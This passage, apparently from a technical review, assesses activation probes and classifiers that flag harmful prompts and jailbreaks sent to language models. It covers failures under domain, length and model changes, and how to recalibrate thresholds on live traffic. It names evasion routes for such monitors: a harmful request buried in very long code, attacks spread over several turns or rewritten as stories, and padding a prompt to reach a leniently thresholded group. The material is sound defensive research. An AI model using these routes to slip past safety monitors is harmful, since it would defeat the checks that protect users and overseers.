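Training on the pairs themselves worked much better. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on some pairs had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on other pairs from the same set, with average errors of 0.04 to 0.11. Classifiers trained on the main set also had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two of the other sets. However, word-frequency classifiers trained on the main set reached about 0.95 without using activations, and adding activations didn't measurably improve them. The harmful and harmless requests evidently still differ in vocabulary, so the probes' success on those two sets doesn't show that they recognised the harmful action.

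A broader training set also helped, even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted directions on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and adjusted them for the spread within classes. With thresholds set on other requests from that collection, the resulting detectors caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they caught 56% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%. Schwarz also changed the prompt format and the way of combining tokens, so the broader data may not explain all of the improvement.

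The pairs aren't perfectly matched. A language model rated 93% of them as having the same topic, but only 72% as having a similar form of request. No second person labelled the pairs, and they are artificial, so the false-positive rates don't predict rates on real traffic. They do show how a detector could wrongly flag requests from users whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects.

### Changes of form, domain and length

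A new domain can make a detector miss attacks or flag harmless prompts. Shire and Kim found that DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about code, although it caught nearly all attacks elsewhere. The word-frequency classifier caught as many attacks in legal text as before, but flagged 25% of harmless legal prompts. A developer who reported only F1 for each domain couldn't tell these failures apart. To test changes of form, the benchmark also includes attacks disguised by replacing letters with digits, look-alike characters or invisible ones.

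For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose validation and test prompts that differed from the training prompts. The ordinary training prompts came partly from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. None of the ordinary validation prompts involved coding, while all of the ordinary test prompts did. The test also included long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by a language model, none of which were in the validation data. A threshold therefore couldn't perform well just by fitting the test distribution.

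Length caused the largest failures. Most of the probes had trained only on short prompts and conversations, while the long harmless test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The long attacks hid a harmful request in similar code. These are the error rates for five of the probes:

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
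|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention, average over tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but averaging still fails on very long prompts. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely affects the average unless the probe gives those tokens an enormous weight.

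Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose a threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate on harmless prompts with 100 independent windows. At the same threshold, a harmless prompt with 1,000 windows has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% chance of a false alarm, and one with 10,000 windows has a 63% chance. Real windows aren't independent, but one probe that used the highest single-token score flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and missed none of the long attacks.

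Averaging the probe's scores within ten-token windows and taking the highest average did well on both kinds of error. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues chose the window probe for further work after comparing test results, so its figures are probably slightly optimistic.

The window probe missed only 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, but it still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A good result on one kind of disguised attack therefore doesn't carry over to others.

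### Replacing the model

When a developer replaces the language model, the old probe may still work on the new one. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a distilled version, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The changes in AUROC were small:

| Successor | XSTest | OR-Bench |
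|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Chat model | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. As in the earlier comparison of harm directions, the old probe lost less AUROC than the angle alone would suggest. On the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the old probe had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.881 for a newly trained probe. A 35° rotation would have reduced the old probe's AUROC to about 0.83 if the classes were equally spread in every direction. A developer should therefore measure the old probe's performance on the new model instead of inferring it from the angle.

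The threshold transferred to the distilled models less well than the ranking did. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

The good ranking results may not hold for other models either. All four families came from Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, and Llorente-Saguer found that in Gemma 3 the base model's direction lost most of its ability to catch harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Training a new probe also improved AUROC on XSTest in all eight of Tsatsos's cases, by 0.006 to 0.033 over the transferred one. If the labelled prompts are still available, retraining is easy enough that reusing the old probe makes sense mainly as a stopgap.

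### Resetting the threshold on real traffic

A developer can reset the threshold without labelling much traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless. Let q be the share of all prompts that the detector flags and π the share that are harmful. Then

q = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × share of harmful prompts caught

If π is 0.1% and the detector flags 1% of traffic, the false-positive rate must be between 0.9% and 1.0%, whatever share of harmful prompts it catches. At very strict thresholds, the possible range is too wide to be useful. If the detector flags only 0.1% of traffic, the flagged prompts could be all harmful or all harmless.

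The procedure could run as follows:

1. Run the detector on live traffic without acting on its flags, using the same model, prompt format and token positions as in deployment.
2. Draw 10,000 recent prompts at random and remove personal information.
3. Set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed.
4. Have people review the 100 or so flagged prompts. Remove the ones that are really harmful from the sample and set the threshold again.
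5. Test the threshold on another 10,000 prompts from a later week. A flagged share above about 1.3% is more than sampling noise would usually produce.
6. Run harmful prompts from held-out sources at the new threshold and record the share caught.

Before launch, the developer can use harmless prompts from a similar product, then repeat the procedure once real traffic arrives. It's also worth repeating after any change to the model, the system prompt or the product.

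An overall flag rate of 1% can hide large differences between groups of users. If half the prompts are short and half are long, the detector could be flagging 0.2% of the short ones and 1.8% of the long ones. The developer can set separate thresholds for different lengths or languages, since the detector can observe these at run time. But an attacker can add text to reach a group with a more lenient threshold, so the developer should also check the share of attacks caught in each group.

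### What a new threshold can't repair

Resetting the threshold works if both classes have shifted together. For a detector with d = 2.5 and an original false-positive rate of 1%, these are the results of four different shifts of one standard deviation:

| Change in scores | Benign flagged, old threshold | Harmful caught, old threshold | Harmful caught after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes rise | 9.2% | 88% | 57% |
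| Both classes fall | 0.04% | 20% | 57% |
| Only benign scores rise | 9.2% | 57% | 20% |
| Only harmful scores fall | 1% | 20% | 20% |

When benign scores rise, benign traffic alone can't show whether harmful scores have risen too. Resetting the threshold restores detection if they have, but cuts it to 20% if they haven't. If only harmful scores fall, the benign scores don't reveal this. The last step of the procedure therefore needs harmful prompts, which should resemble the new traffic in form and length, because old AdvBench commands may still score highly even if the detector misses harmful requests buried in long documents.

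Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that ranks prompts poorly, as the matched pairs showed. In that case, the developer needs better features, more varied training sources, or training pairs that separate the action from the topic. These source-shift tests do not measure resistance to an adaptive attacker.

If the ranking is only partly reliable, the developer can use two thresholds and send the prompts that score between them to a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash this way and got a lower error than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Harmful prompts that score below the lower threshold never reach the slower classifier, so the developer has to set that threshold using harmful prompts from new sources too.
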